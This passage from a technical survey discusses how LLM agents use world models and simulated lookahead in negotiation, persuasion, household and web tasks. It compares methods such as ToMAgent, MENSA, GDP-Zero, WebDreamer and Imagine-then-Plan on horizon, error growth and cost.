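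Using two models causes some problems. Their outputs may be based on different assumptions about the same sale. If the listing doesn't mention delivery, the actor may treat a 150-dollar offer as including it, while the world model treats the buyer as collecting the set. The world model then predicts that the seller will gladly accept an offer that the real seller would find cheeky. An actor may also ignore the prediction, as many agents with an optional simulator do.

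When one model both chooses actions and predicts their results, its predictions are less likely to conflict with its choices, even when those choices are bad. If it rates 170 dollars as a friendly opening offer, it may also predict that the seller will be grateful, so the prediction repeats the mistake it should have exposed. A different model might predict that the seller will ask for more. How often a second model catches such mistakes depends on how different its own mistakes are, and models trained on much the same text probably share many of them.

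### Training the actor on what worked

The rival approach avoids the third premise by training the actor on simulated conversations, so the actor doesn't have to interpret another model's prediction in the middle of a negotiation. The simulations don't all have to be right, since the developers keep only the ones that ended well. Because the simulations run in advance, they can also cover several turns.

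Hwang and colleagues built ToMAgent this way. Their method for choosing training examples, described earlier, simulates up to four turns after each possible message and keeps the messages that work best for both characters, along with the mental states behind them. They took the starting points from 500 episodes of the SOTOPIA-π dataset, cutting the conversations off after at most four turns, before either character was likely to have reached its goal. Each description of the characters' mental states had to cover at least three of beliefs, desires, intentions, emotions and knowledge. Qwen2.5-14B played the partner in the simulations, and Gemini Flash rated the results.

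The model then trained on the selected pairs. If $H$ is the situation and conversation so far, $m^{*}$ the selected mental states and $u^{*}$ the selected message, training minimizes

$$-\log P(m^{*} \mid H) \;-\; \log P(u^{*} \mid H, m^{*})$$

The first term trains the model to write useful mental states, and the second trains it to write a good message based on them. In use, ToMAgent still writes down both characters' current mental states before it speaks, so it doesn't quite act at once. But it doesn't simulate what will happen after its message.

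On the 14 hard scenarios, the average goal scores were:

| Version | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 4.96 | 5.26 | 4.22 |
| Untrained, writes mental states first | 5.27 | 5.86 | 4.80 |
| Trained on messages only | 5.23 | 5.70 | 4.85 |
| Trained on mental states only | 5.42 | 6.30 | 5.06 |
| ToMAgent, trained on both | 5.88 | 6.32 | 5.68 |

ToMAgent had the highest score with all three models, though with Qwen2.5-7B its lead over the version trained only on mental states was negligible. Much of the total gain required no training. Just asking Qwen2.5-7B for the mental states provided 0.60 of the 1.06 points. For the two Qwen models, training on messages alone was no better than this prompt. Writing down what the other character thinks seems to matter at least as much as training on good messages.

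On all 90 scenarios, the results were similar for the smallest model, whose score rose from 5.25 to 6.84. The 7-billion-parameter model started higher and gained less, rising from 7.26 to 7.67. The mental-state prompt alone raised its score only to 7.30.

GPT-5-mini judged these tests, so the model that chose the training examples didn't also grade the results. This reduces the risk that the agent scored well only because it had learned its grader's preferences. But none of the five versions was trained on randomly chosen pairs, so the table doesn't show how much selecting pairs by simulated outcomes contributed. Some of the gain may come from practice with the format.

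The scores also come from self-play, in which both characters run on the same version of the model, so a trained agent always had a trained partner. Each score is the average of the two characters' scores. Hwang and colleagues ran a second test in which the partner was an untrained Qwen model of 3, 7, 14 or 32 billion parameters. Averaged over these four partners, the 7-billion-parameter ToMAgent's own goal score was 4.29, against 4.02 for the untrained agent that wrote mental states first. With the 3-billion-parameter model, training made no real difference to the agent's own score (3.77 against 3.85), although it had raised the self-play score by 0.61. For the small model, most of the benefit seems to depend on having a partner with the same training. This fits the training objective, which rewarded conversations that went well for both sides.

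### One model in every role

A single model can also play all the characters in simulated conversations at once and learn from all of the conversations. *One Model, All Roles* (2026) proposes this for reinforcement learning. The developers specify only the participants' roles and goals, when the conversation ends, and the rewards at the end. Part of the motivation is that systems made of several models tend to grow more complex and become hard to train and coordinate, which is also an argument against separating prediction from action.

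In the television sale, the model would practice both buying and selling. After playing many sellers, it should have some sense of how a seller would react to an opening offer of 170 dollars, even if it never writes that prediction down. But it may learn how to negotiate with itself rather than with people. Human sellers may respond quite differently, and the developers would have no separate predictor to correct.

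*MENSA* (Chang, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) keeps an explicit forecast but uses it more cautiously. The agent's prompt includes the instruction "Keep going until the task completes," so the language model writes its next action and then continues with made-up results and further actions. The program executes the first action and uses the rest, the forecast, as a search query. It searches pieces of the agent's earlier attempts for ones with a matching subgoal and adds them to the actor's prompt, along with others that began in a similar situation. It leaves the forecast itself out of the prompt because the forecast may mention objects that don't exist or get the results wrong. If the forecast for making sugar water involves pouring water into a cup, the search may find an earlier attempt in which the agent first had to turn on the sink.

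A wrong forecast does less damage here, since at worst it retrieves an irrelevant memory. The examples given to the actor are still of real events. A negotiating agent could use the same method to find an earlier sale in which the seller was in a hurry. The disadvantage is that the agent never checks whether its next action is a good one. The program accepts that action before making the forecast, so the forecast can influence only later choices.

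On ScienceWorld, a text game with elementary science experiments, MENSA scored 70.3 out of 100 with GPT-4o-mini. SSO, the best earlier method in the comparison, scored 54.5. It also learns from past attempts, but it asks the model to plan its next subgoal. With the small model Phi-3-mini, MENSA scored 32.6 and SSO scored 20.7. On a task in the game NetHack, again with GPT-4o-mini, MENSA scored 50, SSO scored 10, and Reflexion, another earlier method, scored 20.

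It is less clear how much of this comes from the forecast. With Llama 3 8B, MENSA scored 45.0 on ScienceWorld. When Chang and colleagues removed the forecast-based search and kept only the search for similar situations, it scored 41.4, about the same as SSO's 41.6. So the forecast added 3.6 points with that model, roughly MENSA's whole lead over SSO. The agent did best with three-step forecasts. Neither game involves persuading anyone, so the experiments don't test the harder problem of forecasting what another person will do.

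### Stronger reasoning models

The models in the SOTOPIA-hard grid date from 2024 and 2025. A model that reasons better might predict the seller's reaction without being asked, and an outside prediction would then add nothing new. The results for o3 already suggest that whether another model's notes help depends on the task, since o1's notes helped o3 a great deal on FANToM but slightly hurt it on ParaToMi and HiToM.

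Hwang and colleagues also tried the mental-state prompt with GPT-5-nano, the smallest GPT-5 model. On the hard scenarios, its goal score rose from 6.24 to 6.67, and its relationship score, which runs from −5 to 5, rose from 0.77 to 1.51. The model generated these mental states itself, so it could apparently already infer useful information about its partner but didn't use it without the prompt. This result supports adding an explicit step for reasoning about the partner, but not necessarily a second model.

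The newer experiments described in earlier sections also suggest that, for a strong model, how an agent uses its predictions may matter more than whether it has any. In Fei and Zhao's tests, recent OpenAI and Anthropic models did much better with a full simulation than with step-by-step reasoning alone, so ordinary reasoning hadn't made the simulation unnecessary. But when Sun and colleagues reran Foresee and Act with newer models, it barely helped, while their own more elaborate system gained about a point.

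DSWM, whose acting models included Claude Sonnet 5, provides the most direct evidence for using a separate predictor. Its small world model's predictions helped a lot in price negotiations but little in mediation. The advantage in negotiations probably doesn't come from better general reasoning, because the world model is tiny next to Claude Sonnet 5. The world model had learned what happened in thousands of repeated conversations of the same kind, which an actor can't reconstruct through more reasoning. For strong actors, such learned information about their conversation partners seems a better reason to add a second model than differences in ability between general-purpose models.

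### The missing comparison

The SOTOPIA-hard results don't settle whether one model or two works better, because the scores aren't comparable. ToMAgent, with 7 billion parameters, scored 6.32, and the much larger agents with GPT-4.1 or Llama 4 Maverick as their world model averaged 6.34 and 6.36. But ToMAgent's score is an average over two copies of it playing each other, with GPT-5-mini as the judge, while the other scores are for one player facing GPT-4o. Against a fixed partner, ToMAgent's own score was closer to 4.3. Zhou and colleagues cite ToMAgent but don't test against it, and none of the five versions that Hwang and colleagues compare has a separate world model.

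A matched comparison would start from one acting model and run it, with the same partners and the same judge, in six versions:

- acting at once
- writing down the partner's mental state before it speaks
- using its own predictions of the partner's reply
- using another model's predictions
- trained on simulated outcomes, without predictions in use
- trained on simulated outcomes and using another model's predictions

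The versions should also have the same simulated experience. DSWM learned from thousands of sets of repeated conversations, so an actor trained on a few hundred episodes would be at a disadvantage whichever approach is better. Researchers could generate one set of simulated conversations and use it both to train the actor and to train a separate predictor for an untrained copy of that actor. If the trained actor did as well as the untrained copy with its predictor, developers who can retrain their actor would have little reason to run a separate predictor on every turn. Researchers should also test both versions with kinds of partners that were absent from the simulations, such as sellers who lie about other bids, because the actor's trained habits and the predictor's forecasts are most likely to fail in different ways with unfamiliar partners.

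## How many steps to simulate

Zhou and colleagues tested Foresee and Act only at a horizon of one step. They wanted to find out whether a single predicted state helps at all, while limiting computation and the build-up of errors. Their results are therefore no evidence for or against longer simulations. But most negotiations take several exchanges, and an offer that gets a friendly reply can still lead to a bad deal.

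### Four meanings of "steps"

Papers on lookahead use words like "steps", "depth" and "rounds" for four different numbers:

| Number | What a higher number adds in the television sale |
|---|---|
| Horizon | The exchanges that follow the seller's next reply |
| Refinement rounds | More rewrites of one offer, each checked against the seller's next reply |
| Sampled continuations per action | More of the ways the seller might respond to one offer |
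| Tree-search simulations | More visits to a tree of possible conversations, whose branches can have different lengths |

Only the horizon determines how far ahead a rollout goes. An agent can sample fifty replies to an offer of 120 dollars without predicting what follows any of them. It can also simulate one conversation all the way to the handover of the television, which is a long horizon with a single continuation. In a tree search, fifty simulations may mean fifty short rollouts from different offers or a few long rollouts from one.

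Papers also differ in what they count as a step. Some count every message, so their ten steps are only five exchanges. *A General Highly Accurate Online Planning Method Integrating Large Language Models* (2025) reports that its dialogue agent performed better at level 2 than at level 1. A level in that paper is a layer of search, and a level-2 search runs level-1 searches repeatedly and learns from the best of them. The result supports more search, but not necessarily simulating more steps ahead.

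### What the next reply leaves out

Suppose the buyer has offered 130 dollars and the seller has asked for 160. The acting model considers two messages:

- "160 is fine, let's settle it."
- "I can do 140, and I'll collect it tonight."

At a horizon of one, the world model predicts the reply "Deal!" to the offer of 160 and "Hmm, 150?" to 140. Accepting 160 looks better because it brings a sale and a gain of 10 dollars, while the other message brings no sale yet.

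Simulating another step reverses the ranking of the two options. If the buyer agrees to 160 dollars, they then ask for the address. The seller now thinks the buyer has money to spare and mentions that the wall bracket costs another 10 dollars. If the buyer pays, the total is 170 dollars and there is no gain. If the buyer offers 140 dollars instead, they then accept the counteroffer of 150, and the sale goes through with a gain of 20 dollars.

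The agent simulates again at every turn, so it doesn't have to foresee everything. It could still refuse to pay for the bracket, but it can't take back its quick agreement to 160 dollars, so a longer simulation would have helped before it agreed. One step is enough to catch the bad opening offer of 170 dollars, because the problem shows up in the seller's next reply.

### How errors and branches grow

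Each additional simulated step is another chance for the world model to be wrong. If it predicts each reply correctly with probability 0.9, independently of the others, it gets five in a row right with probability $0.9^5 \approx 0.59$.

Some wrong replies matter little. For example, a simulated counteroffer of 155 instead of 150 may lead to much the same deal. The errors are also unlikely to be independent. A world model that simulates a patient seller when the real one is in a hurry will get many replies wrong in the same direction, while one that simulates the right kind of seller will tend to stay right. The chance of five correct replies may therefore be higher than 0.59, but running more simulations won't average out a mistake they all share.

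A more general calculation compares probabilities. The **total variation distance** between two distributions is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. If the real seller accepts an offer with probability 0.30 and otherwise makes a counteroffer, and the model predicts 0.25 for acceptance, the distance is 0.05. Suppose that the distance is at most $e$ at every step, and that the final outcome lies between 0 and 1. If $V$ is the true expected outcome and $\hat{V}$ is the one in the simulation, then after $H$ steps

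$$|\hat{V} - V| \le H e$$

We can see why by replacing the real seller with the simulated seller one step at a time. Each replacement shifts at most $e$ of the probability to other replies. A different reply can change the outcome by at most 1, so each replacement changes the expected outcome by at most $e$, and $H$ replacements change it by at most $He$.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation*, prove a version of this for negotiations, where the error can differ from turn to turn and the total error is the sum over turns. The error limit must hold in every situation the simulation can reach, including unusual ones that never came up in the world model's training. The simulated agent must also continue in the same way as the real one.

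In the television sale, the buyer's best possible result is a gain of 30 dollars, at a price of 140. With $e = 0.05$, the value of an opening offer can be off by up to 0.25, or 7.50 dollars, after five steps. After one step, it can be off by up to 1.50 dollars. The openings at 120 and 135 differ in value by 2.50 dollars, so two errors of that size in opposite directions can already reverse their order.

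If the model underestimates one option and overestimates another, the agent can lose more than $He$ by choosing the wrong one. Suppose the real seller accepts "120, and I can collect it tonight" with probability 0.60 and "120, take it or leave it" with probability 0.40, while the model puts these at 0.49 and 0.50. Neither probability is off by more than 0.11, but the agent picks the second message and lowers its chance of a sale by 0.20. In general, the loss can approach $2He$. Xiangyu Liu and colleagues give $He$ as the limit for this loss too, but the example exceeds it.

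The number of possible conversations grows much faster than the error. If the agent considers 4 actions at each step and the seller has 3 possible replies to each, every step multiplies the number of endpoints, or leaves, by 12:

| Horizon | Chance that all replies are right (0.9 each) | Largest error in expected outcome ($e$ = 0.05) | Leaves of the full tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 12 |
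| 2 | 0.81 | 0.10 | 144 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.15 | 1,728 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.25 | 248,832 |

A single rollout follows one path, so the compute it needs grows only in proportion to the horizon. But at a horizon of three, it reaches just one of the 1,728 leaves, and a different random reply could have led to a different one.

### Estimating the value of an unfinished conversation

Stopping early also causes an error, because a short simulation often ends before a sale. An agent that counts an unfinished conversation as zero would buy now at $169, for a gain of $1, instead of making an offer that leads to a counteroffer and then a sale at $150.

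The usual remedy is to add an estimate of what the situation at the end of the simulation is worth:

$$\hat{Q}_H(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,r_1 + \dots + r_H + \hat{V}(s_H)\,]$$

The rewards $r_1$ to $r_H$ come from the simulated steps, and $\hat{V}(s_H)$ is the estimated value of everything after them. If the agent knows from past sales that a counteroffer of 160 at this stage leads to an average gain of 16 dollars, it can stop simulating at the counteroffer and use that figure. With a perfect estimate, one step would be enough. DSWM uses this method when it attaches a final outcome to each predicted reply.

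If the estimate after $H$ steps is off by at most $\delta_H$, the total error is at most $He + \delta_H$. Each additional step adds $e$ to this bound, but $\delta_H$ usually shrinks as the end of the conversation gets closer. Another step is therefore worthwhile only if it reduces $\delta_H$ by more than $e$. Suppose $e$ is 0.05 and the estimate is off by up to 0.20 after one step, 0.10 after two and 0.08 after three. The bounds are then 0.25, 0.20 and 0.23, so two steps give the best guarantee.

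In reinforcement learning, *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang et al., 2015) shows that a planner with an inaccurate model can do better by planning over a shorter horizon than the one its performance is judged on. The paper compares this to overfitting, because a longer horizon gives the planner more policies to choose from and so more chances to find one that looks good only because of the model's mistakes. *When to Trust Your Model* (Janner et al., 2019) found that a worst-case analysis gave reason not to use model-generated data at all, but that short rollouts starting from real situations were justified once the analysis included how well learned models generalize in practice. The paper used these rollouts to train a policy, but a lookahead agent that starts again from the partner's real reply at each turn likewise keeps old errors out of its next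 simulation.

### Simulating a negotiation to the end

An agent can avoid the estimate by simulating until there is a deal or someone leaves. Mike Lewis and colleagues did this in *Deal or No Deal?*, with a small neural network that had learned negotiation from human conversations. Two players divided a few objects that they valued differently. The program drafted several messages, simulated the rest of the conversation repeatedly for each one, and sent the message with the highest average score. The same network also played the other side, so the replies it predicted were the ones it would have given in the other player's place.

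Xiangyu Liu and colleagues use a similar procedure with current language models, but base the simulated partner on the real partner's past behavior. The same two agents negotiate repeatedly. In one game, a seller whose costs are 43 bargains with a buyer whose budget is 63, in at most ten messages. In another, the players exchange resources they value differently. Before each message, the acting model lists five strategies, such as splitting the difference, and drafts a message for each. A second model summarizes the partner's habits from the record of earlier games and plays the partner. The program simulates the rest of the game after each draft and sends the draft with the best result.

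The simulating model has instructions to assume the best outcome for the agent when it is unsure how the partner would respond. This makes sense in a repeated game, where the agent tries promising tactics and learns from the partner's real responses. In a single television sale, the buyer would have no later game in which to use what it learned, and five optimistic simulated replies in a row could make a hopeless offer look excellent.

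Xiangyu Liu and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, Qwen3 and Llama 3.3 in two positions in each game, giving twelve comparisons. In eleven of them, simulating to the end improved the agent's result more than having a model judge the five drafts without simulation. It also did better than having the acting model write out all the simulated conversations in its own reasoning, again in eleven of twelve comparisons. Several margins were smaller than the variation in the results, but the pattern is fairly consistent.

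This is good evidence that simulation improves a choice among drafts. It is weaker evidence for simulating many steps, because no version stopped after the partner's next reply. The researchers varied the length of the games, but the simulations always ran to the end. They also point out that the simulated agent continues with its ordinary policy, although the real agent will run new simulations at its next turn. An agent could correct this by running simulations within its simulations, but the computation required grows exponentially with the number of layers.

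### GDP-Zero's tree search

Tree search explores promising conversations more than others, and can stop simulating each one early by estimating its value. *Prompt-Based Monte-Carlo Tree Search for Goal-oriented Dialogue Policy Planning* (Yu, Chen and Yu, 2023) presents GDP-Zero, which uses one language model for the whole search, without special training. Its task is to persuade someone to donate to the charity Save the Children. It chooses from a fixed set of dialogue acts, such as a logical appeal or a request to donate, and then writes a message that carries out the chosen act.

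Each simulation has four stages:

1. **Selection.** Starting from the real conversation, the program follows the dialogue act with the highest score, then the highest-scoring act after that, until it reaches a point it hasn't explored yet. Along the way, the language model writes the messages of both sides.
2. **Expansion.** The language model suggests a next act 15 times, and the program turns the counts into probabilities. Acts the model never suggested get a small probability too.
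3. **Evaluation.** The program adds a question asking whether the person would donate, and the language model answers it ten times in the person's role. Answers count from −1 for a refusal to 1 for a donation, and their average is the value of this point in the conversation.
4. **Backpropagation.** The program updates the average value of every act on the path.

The score used in selection balances what has worked against what the search has neglected. As Yu and colleagues print it, the score is

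$$Q(a) + c\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(b)}}{1 + N(a)}$$

Here $Q(a)$ is the average value found so far after act $a$, $N(a)$ is the number of visits to $a$, the sum is the total visits to all acts at that point, and $c$ is a constant, which they set to 1. (The standard formula also multiplies the second term by the act's probability from the expansion stage.) Suppose that in a sale the search has visited "offer quick collection" three times, with an average value of 0.4, and "point out a scratch" once, with a value of 0.3. Their scores are 0.4 + 2/4 = 0.9 and 0.3 + 2/2 = 1.3. An unvisited act with a starting value of zero scores 0 + 2/1 = 2, so the search tries it next.

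After the last simulation, GDP-Zero chooses the act with the most visits. It then sends the message with the highest estimated value among those already written for that act.

GDP-Zero's tree stores sequences of acts, not particular messages. At each point, GDP-Zero writes up to three versions of the conversation and picks among them at random on later visits, so that everything further down the branch doesn't depend on one unusual simulated reply. When Yu and colleagues removed parts of the method, they found that this feature contributed most to how persuasive the messages were.

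GDP-Zero was tested with 5, 10, 20 and 50 simulations at 154 points in recorded conversations, with ChatGPT as both its underlying model and the judge. The judge preferred GDP-Zero's response to one from ChatGPT without planning in 50.7%, 50.9%, 53.2% and 59.3% of cases, respectively. Extra simulations also try more acts and improve the averages, so these results don't isolate the effect of depth. Giving untried acts a higher starting value raised the rate for 10 simulations to 57.8%, almost as high as for 50. Compared with the messages people had actually written, GDP-Zero's responses won between 87% and 91% of the time, with no clear trend, and those from ChatGPT alone won 89%.

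People who talked to the chatbots rated GDP-Zero as more convincing than ChatGPT (4.38 against 4.10 out of 5) and less manipulative (2.29 against 2.96), though each version had only 35 to 40 raters. In these conversations, GDP-Zero used ten simulations to choose among seven possible acts. The first simulation only prepares the starting point, so if the search tries each act once, only two are left to look further ahead. The advantage over ChatGPT came mostly from shallow lookahead with an estimate of the final result.

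DSWM did better than GDP-Zero in the price negotiations described earlier, even though it simulates only the next reply. A good estimate of the final result may also help explain this, though DSWM's training on similar negotiations is another possible reason.

### Longer horizons on websites

The most direct test of the horizon, or number of steps simulated, uses web tasks. Gu and colleagues' WebDreamer proposes several actions and drops those that seem irrelevant. For each remaining action, it predicts how the page will change, proposes the next action, predicts the next change, and so on up to the chosen horizon. GPT-4o rates each simulated path as complete (1), on track (0.5) or wrong (0). WebDreamer averages several ratings per path, takes the action with the best average, and plans again from the real page.

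Gu and colleagues tested WebDreamer with horizons of one, two and three steps on 100 tasks on real websites, using GPT-4o as the world model. Without simulation, the agent completed 26% of the tasks, and a horizon of one raised this to 37%. Horizons of two and three also improved on 26%, but by less. A difference of a few tasks between horizons could be chance, but the simulations suggest a cause. The model tended to generate next actions that would help with the task, even when the predicted page didn't offer them. After a step or two, every path looked promising, and the ratings no longer separated good first actions from bad ones.

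So the problem came from the simulated agent as well as the simulated website. The same could happen in a sale if the simulated buyer always found a clever answer. The buyer might open at 170 dollars, say "Sorry, I meant 130", and reach a friendly deal at 150, which would make opening at 170 look as good as opening at 120.

Gu and colleagues also tried a horizon of zero on a set of shopping tasks, with GPT-4o rating the proposed actions without simulating their results. This did only slightly better than acting immediately and much worse than the full system, so most of the benefit came from simulating the first step.

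### Choosing the horizon at each turn

The number of steps worth simulating varies from turn to turn. A buyer might need a long simulation before making the first offer but hardly needs one to arrange a collection time. Before each action, the agent in *Imagine-then-Plan* (Youwei Liu, Jian Wang and colleagues, 2026) chooses how many steps to simulate, from zero up to a maximum. The acting model and a trained world model then take turns until the simulation reaches that length, and the acting model receives the result before choosing an action.

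In the version without extra training for the agent, the acting model simply judges from the task and the present situation how far to look ahead. In the trained version, a small added component makes this choice. Its first training examples come from expert solutions, which show the right action $a^*$ but not how far the expert looked ahead. The researchers therefore label each situation $s$ with the horizon

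$$\tilde{K} = \arg\max_{k}\,\big[\log p(a^* \mid s, \hat{\tau}^{(k)}) - \lambda k\big]$$

Here $\hat{\tau}^{(k)}$ is a simulated future of $k$ steps, $p$ is the probability the acting model then assigns to the expert's action, and $\lambda$ is a penalty for each step. At a penalty of 0.2, a further step has to raise that probability by about 22% to be worthwhile. The simulated futures follow the expert's own actions, which may reveal the answer and make lookahead seem more useful than it is. In the last stage, the agent practices in the real environment, with a reward for success and a small penalty for each simulated step. Without this stage, success on the household tasks of ALFWorld fell from 88.6% to 71.4%.

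ALFWorld is a text game with tasks such as heating an object and putting it on a shelf, which take about eight actions on average. With a fixed horizon, success rose as the horizon increased to three steps, then fell. The predicted facts became less accurate as the horizon grew, so beyond three steps the extra foresight no longer made up for the errors. Letting the agent choose its horizon worked better than any fixed horizon and used less computation than the long fixed ones. It also worked better than choosing the horizon at random, so the benefit came from matching the horizon to the situation, not just from varying it.

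The table shows the share of 140 ALFWorld tasks that agents based on Qwen3-8B completed:

| Method | No extra agent training | With agent training |
|---|---|---|
| Standard agent | 19.3% | 70.7% |
| Choosing among several drafts, no world model | 36.4% | 78.1% |
| Imagine-then-Plan | 41.4% | 88.6% |

The drafting method used about as much computation as Imagine-then-Plan. Without agent training, drafting accounts for most of the improvement over the standard agent, and the simulations add only 5 points, or seven tasks. With training, the simulations add over 10 points.

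Simulating three steps ahead worked best where actions have predictable results, such as heating a potato in a microwave. That number doesn't carry over to negotiations, because a seller's reply can vary, but the method of choosing it might. A negotiating agent's horizon should probably also depend on how well the agent knows its partner.

### A perfect simulator that stops too early

So far, the main argument for short simulations has been that predictions get worse with each step. Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026), in *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, found that a short simulation can fail even when every prediction is correct. They used a simulated robot arm with tasks such as opening drawers and moving objects. The planner simulates many sequences of movements and picks the one that comes closest to a target image. Most of their world models predict compressed descriptions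 of images, but for one test they used the simulator itself, which makes no errors.

With five-step simulations and a perfect predictor, the arm reached targets five steps away in 92% of attempts and targets twenty steps away in 41%. With the learned world model, it reached the more distant targets in 40% of attempts, so better predictions would hardly have helped at that distance. Making the learned model's predictor 81 times larger also did not extend the distance over which it could guide the arm.

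The problem is the estimate at the end of the simulation. The planner rates a state higher the more it looks like the target, but progress often requires a detour. The gripper has to move into position before it can grasp an object, and this may take it further from the target at first. A buyer's agent would have the same problem if it rated each simulated conversation by how far the seller's price had come down. Asking "When do you need it gone?" doesn't lower the price, but the answer may lead to the best deal.

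Alrasheed and colleagues then used the learned model to control the arm through whole tasks, which took an expert between 16 and 53 steps:

| Planning method | Success |
|---|---|
| Five steps ahead, never checking the real result | 23% |
| Thirty steps ahead, never checking the real result | 36% |
| Five steps ahead, planning again after every step | 30% |
| Thirty steps ahead, planning again, same computation as five | 47% |
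| Thirty steps ahead, planning again, six times the computation | 52% |
| Five steps ahead, planning again, with intermediate targets five steps away | 76% |

Five-step simulations stopped too far from the target to be informative, so longer simulations helped here, even though prediction errors built up over thirty steps. Replanning after every step is standard practice, but it added only 7 points with a short simulation. Intermediate targets helped most, but they came from an expert's solution to the same task, which an agent facing a new task wouldn't have.

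These steps are small arm movements, so thirty of them aren't comparable to thirty exchanges in a conversation. The planner also searches over movements the arm can make, which avoids the imaginary buttons that misled WebDreamer. A negotiating agent could borrow the intermediate target. The buyer might first aim to find out why the seller is selling, which one or two steps can cover, instead of simulating the whole sale.

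### Long simulations for training conversational agents

Several newer conversational systems run their long simulations in advance and train an agent on the results, as ToMAgent does with up to four further turns. *STRETCH the Boundaries* (2026) trains a buyer this way for sales based on online listings, with GPT-4o-mini as the seller. For each possible reply, the program simulates the rest of the conversation several times and rewards the reply according to how many simulations end in a deal within the budget. This is meant to prevent "myopic, single-turn appeasement", the mistake of the buyer who agreed to 160 dollars too quickly. But counting deals doesn't distinguish a price of 145 dollars from one of 170, so a reply that always led to a sale at the buyer's limit would earn the maximum reward.

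Baruch, Butman and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Tree Optimization*, compared different lengths of simulation. They trained a small model, Llama-2-7B, to counsel simulated patients about smoking or obesity. At each turn, the model wrote several responses. GPT-3.5 played the patients and rated the responses. In one version it rated them immediately, and in the other it rated them after five more simulated turns, alternating between counselor and patient. Over seven rounds, the researchers trained the model to prefer the highest-rated response to the lowest-rated one.

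The untrained model averaged 3.45 on questionnaires about the sessions. Training without simulation raised this to 3.78 by the fourth round, but it fell to 3.57 by the seventh. Baruch and colleagues report that five simulated turns gave the highest and most stable scores. GPT-3.5 again played the patients and did the rating, so the model may partly have learned to produce responses that GPT-3.5 rates highly. The comparison is between five turns and none, so it doesn't show whether simulating only the patient's next reply would have been enough.

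## When a simulation is worth its cost

Every simulated reply takes computation and time, so an agent that simulates more replies or more steps pays more. A simulation is worth its cost only if it changes the agent's choice, changes it for the better often enough, and costs less than the agent gains. In symbols, its net value is

$$d\,\big[\,bG - (1-b)L\,\big] - C$$

Here $d$ is the probability that the simulation changes the choice, and $b$ is the share of those changes that are improvements. $G$ is the average gain from an improvement, $L$ is the average loss from a change for the worse, and $C$ is the cost of the simulation, including any cost of waiting for it.

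Suppose that in the television sale, simulation changes the buyer's message in 30% of turns. Seven in ten of these changes save the buyer 10 dollars on average, and the other three lose the buyer 8 dollars on average. The simulation needs six extra model calls each turn, at 2 cents each. Its net value per turn is then 0.3 × (0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 8) − 0.12 = 1.26 dollars. If only four in ten changes were improvements, the buyer would lose money even if the simulation were free. If the item were worth a twentieth as much, and the gains and losses shrank in proportion, the changed messages would save the buyer about 7 cents per turn, less than the 12 cents the calls cost.

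### Predictions of what the model already knows

A model's own predictions may hardly improve its choices at all. Chen and Chen (2026), in *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents*, tested this in ALFWorld, the text game with household tasks. At 1,590 points in the game, a model rated four possible actions, and a planning program worked out which of them led to the shortest solution. Between conditions, the researchers changed only a short note attached to each action. The table shows how often the model rated a best action highest:

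| Note attached to each action | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 27B | Gemma 31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.7% | 85.3% | 85.3% |
| The purpose of the action | 69.6% | 86.4% | 87.0% |
| The model's own prediction of the result | 66.5% | 85.2% | 85.3% |
| The model's prediction for a different action | 62.5% | 78.2% | 77.0% |
| The real result | 78.7% | 93.8% | 93.3% |

The notes clearly affected the models' choices, since real results helped and mismatched predictions hurt. But the models' own predictions made no measurable difference. Much depended on whether an action was possible, and Llama predicted success for 86% of the actions that failed. The two larger models correctly predicted more failures, but mostly when they had already rated the impossible action last. In one scene, Llama was at a garbage can that contained the CD it needed. It predicted that going to the same can would reveal the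 CD, then rated that useless move above picking the CD up.

Qwen's predictions raised Llama's accuracy by 5.0 points, so a second model can help if it provides information the first one lacks.

Self-simulation helped over whole games. The Qwen model completed 81.3% of 134 games when it rated actions without notes and 90.3% with its own predictions. However, a note that only repeated what the agent had last seen at the place in question provided 6.0 of those 9.0 points, so simulation added only three points, or four games, beyond this reminder. Before adding simulation, a developer should therefore check how much of the gain a reminder would provide.

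### Counting the calls

An agent that acts at once makes one model call per turn. If it instead selects among $K$ candidate actions with a horizon of one, it makes one call to propose the candidates, $K$ calls to predict what follows from each, and one call to choose. With five candidates, that is seven calls, or seven times as many as a plain agent makes. More samples and longer horizons quickly add to the total:

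| Procedure | Calls per turn | With five candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Acting at once | 1 | 1 |
| One predicted reply per candidate | $K + 2$ | 7 |
| One three-step rollout per candidate | $5K + 2$ | 27 |
| Thirty sampled replies per candidate | $30K + 2$ | 152 |

A three-step rollout takes five calls, three to predict results and two to write the agent's later actions. Drafting each candidate in a separate call, or having another model rate each predicted result, adds more calls.

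Seven calls can cost less than seven times as much as one, because a small world model is much cheaper per call than a large acting model. They can also take less than seven times as long. The five predictions don't depend on each other, so they can run at the same time, and the agent waits for only three calls in a row. Running the predictions in parallel doesn't reduce the total cost of the seven calls.

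Pham and colleagues measured the cost of several kinds of prediction on SOTOPIA, all made by versions of the same small model. The figures are for one candidate action:

| Prediction | Tokens generated | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Expected values only | 112 | 0.19 s |
| One future | 438 | 0.61 s |
| DSWM: several replies with probabilities | 812 | 1.28 s |
| Thirty sampled futures | 13,140 | 6.20 s |

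DSWM generated about one sixteenth as many tokens (words or parts of words) as the thirty samples and took about a fifth of the time. The difference in time is smaller, probably because many of the samples ran in parallel. With four candidates, DSWM generates about 3,200 tokens per turn and the sampling method about 52,600.

Agents using the thirty samples had a goal score 1.11 points lower than agents using DSWM, even though sampling took more computation. Expected values alone used a seventh as many tokens as DSWM and led to a score 0.62 points lower, so a developer on a tight budget might reasonably choose them. The times cover only prediction on one hardware setup, and Pham and colleagues warn against reading them as a general speed advantage. Collecting the data, training the models and running the evaluations took about 640 more GPU-hours, which makes sense only if the agent will have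 many similar conversations.

### Simulating a website or using it

An agent that can undo an action can try it instead of simulating it. Hyungjoo Chae and colleagues compared the two approaches in *Web Agents with World Models* (2024). Their agent, WMA, predicts only what an action would change on a web page, because most of the page stays the same after a click and a full page took about 4,000 tokens on average, even in a simplified text form.

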